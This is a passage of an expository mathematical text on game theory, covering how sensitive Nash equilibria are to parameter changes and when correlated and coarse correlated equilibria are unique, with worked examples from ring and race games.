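Equal weights are a modelling choice about how the players divide the burden of meeting the constraint. That choice is natural when the players contribute to the constraint in the same way. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) observes that equal shadow prices have become the default in this field, partly because standard solvers can then handle the problem, and that many works do not mention the assumption. An analyst who reports a unique solution of this kind should also report the weights used.

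### How far the equilibrium moves

Estimated costs are never exact, so a unique equilibrium is of most use when small errors move it only a little. Let L be a bound on how fast any player's marginal costs change with the parameters of the game. If F is a uniform block P-function with constant η, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that a change of size d in the parameters moves the equilibrium by at most

(L/η)·d.

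The proof extends the P-matrix section's argument for a change in the intercepts. Only the original game has to pass the test. Every equilibrium of the changed game lies within this distance of the original equilibrium, even if there are several. If the strategy sets are unbounded, the changed game may have no equilibrium. If they are bounded, a similar bound covers changes in the network.

Close to a threshold, η is small and the bound is weak. Suppose two players choose non-negative efforts, with intercepts of 1 and a weight of 0.99 on each other's effort. The game is strongly monotone, and each player chooses about 0.503. If player 1's intercept rises by 1%, the equilibrium becomes about (1.005, 0.005), so player 1 now supplies almost all the effort. The equilibrium has moved by 0.71, while the bound, with L = 1 and η = 0.005, is 2. With a weight of 0.5, the same change in the intercept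 moves the equilibrium only from (0.667, 0.667) to (0.68, 0.66).

A game can also be close to the limit of one test without its equilibrium being sensitive to small changes. In the ring at c = 2, the constant of strong monotonicity is zero, so a sensitivity bound based on it would be infinite. But A is still far from losing the P-matrix property, and a small change in the intercepts moves the equilibrium by at most 1/√3 (about 0.58) times the size of the change.

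If A is positive definite at the equilibrium and strict complementarity holds, the equilibrium also has a derivative. When each player picks one non-negative number, we delete the rows and columns of A for the players who choose zero, then invert what remains. The entries of the inverse show how each remaining player's choice responds to each intercept.

Such derivatives describe only the equilibrium where we compute them. In the race game, effort at the symmetric equilibrium always rises with s. Parise and Ozdaglar show that two unequal equilibria appear at s ≈ 0.4866. The symmetric equilibrium then becomes unstable under the continuous process, and they show that the unequal ones are stable. Total effort at the unequal equilibria is 5 + 1/s while both players are below the cap. Total effort at a stable equilibrium therefore rises with s until s ≈ 0.4866 and then falls, from about 7.05 at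 that point to 6.67 at s = 0.6.

### Mixed and correlated equilibria

The tests compare profiles in which each player chooses a definite number. If each player's cost is strictly convex in their own choice, there is also no equilibrium in which players randomise independently. A player's expected cost is then an average of strictly convex functions, so it is strictly convex too and has at most one minimiser, which leaves the player no reason to randomise. Every P-matrix has a positive diagonal, so every linear-quadratic game that passes the P-matrix test meets this convexity condition.

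Correlated equilibria are harder to exclude. A player can infer something about the others' choices from a mediator's private recommendation, so different recommendations can each be a best reply. In the ring with intercepts of 1, suppose a mediator picks one of the three players at random and tells that player to choose 1 and the other two to choose 0. The chosen player knows that the others choose 0, so 1 is the best reply. A player told to choose 0 knows that the player before is equally likely to choose 0 or 1, so the best reply is max(0, 1 − c/2). This is 0 whenever c is at least 2, so the recommendations then form a correlated equilibrium.

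So for c ≥ 2 the ring has one Nash equilibrium and at least one other correlated equilibrium. The players may well prefer the mediator's plan, since at c = 3 it gives each of them an average cost of −1/6, compared with −1/32 at the Nash equilibrium.

Uniqueness of the correlated equilibrium therefore needs a condition stronger than the P-matrix property. For potential games, *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games* (Neyman, 1997) proved that a smooth, strictly concave potential on compact strategy sets is enough (strictly convex if the game is written in costs). This generalised Liu's result for linear Cournot competition. *Correlated equilibrium and concave games* (Ui, 2008) showed that Rosen's condition is also enough on compact strategy sets, with or without a potential.

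To see why, let x* be the Nash equilibrium and x the mediator's recommendation, and suppose each player considers moving alone a small fraction of the way from their part of x towards their part of x*. To first order, the sum of their savings is proportional to F(x)·(x − x*). By strict monotonicity, this exceeds F(x*)·(x − x*) whenever x differs from x*, and F(x*)·(x − x*) is non-negative by the variational inequality. Unless the mediator always recommends x*, the expected total saving is therefore positive, so at least one player gains by disobeying.

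Ui also lets each player's weight depend on that player's own choice, which covers some costs that are not convex. For example, a single player with cost x²/(1 + x²) has marginal cost 2x/(1 + x²)². Multiplying this by the weight (1 + x²)² gives 2x, which is strictly increasing.

The ring with intercepts of 1 is strongly monotone when c is between −1 and 2, which rules out any correlated equilibrium other than the Nash equilibrium. Ui's later theorem on Bayesian games covers the case of unbounded choices. The mediator's plan shows that the upper limit of 2 is exact.

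The uniqueness of the correlated equilibrium also matters when players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, study games in which each player knows, with high probability, that their own payoffs are those of the model. They call a Nash equilibrium strongly robust if every Bayesian equilibrium of every such game is close to it. They prove that, under some continuity conditions, a Nash equilibrium is strongly robust exactly when it is the only correlated equilibrium. In the ring with c ≥ 2, the Nash equilibrium fails this requirement even if everyone is certain of the payoffs, because private signals can replace the mediator.

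Rosen's condition is not necessary for strong robustness. Einy and colleagues prove that every Tullock contest, in which players win a prize with probabilities proportional to their efforts, has a unique correlated equilibrium. One such contest is the game with two bidders for a shared resource, which no choice of player weights makes strictly monotone. If a two-player constant-sum game has a unique Nash equilibrium and neither player randomises in it, that equilibrium is also the unique correlated equilibrium.

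If players must instead decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear a recommendation, a plan they would all accept is a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) applies this concept to players who delegate their choices to a platform or cartel that cannot punish those who stay out. It characterises the finite games in which the concept gives a single prediction.

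This requirement is weaker, so the ring can have more equilibria of this kind. At c = 1.5 the mediator's plan is no longer a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears 0 would rather choose 1/4. But a player who must decide in advance expects a cost of −1/6 from joining, and at best −1/8 from staying out and choosing 1/2. So all three players would join, even though the game is strongly monotone.

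To find the exact range, let v = x − x*. A player who switches permanently to their part of x* saves Fᵢ(x)vᵢ − ½vᵢ². The total saving is at least v·Av − ½‖v‖², which is positive for every non-zero v if the smallest eigenvalue of S exceeds 1/2. In the ring, this holds when −1/2 < c < 1. Outside that range, the mediator can produce further coarse correlated equilibria by coordinating small variations around x*. Neighbours move in opposite directions on average when c ≥ 1, and all players move together when −1 < c ≤ −1/2.
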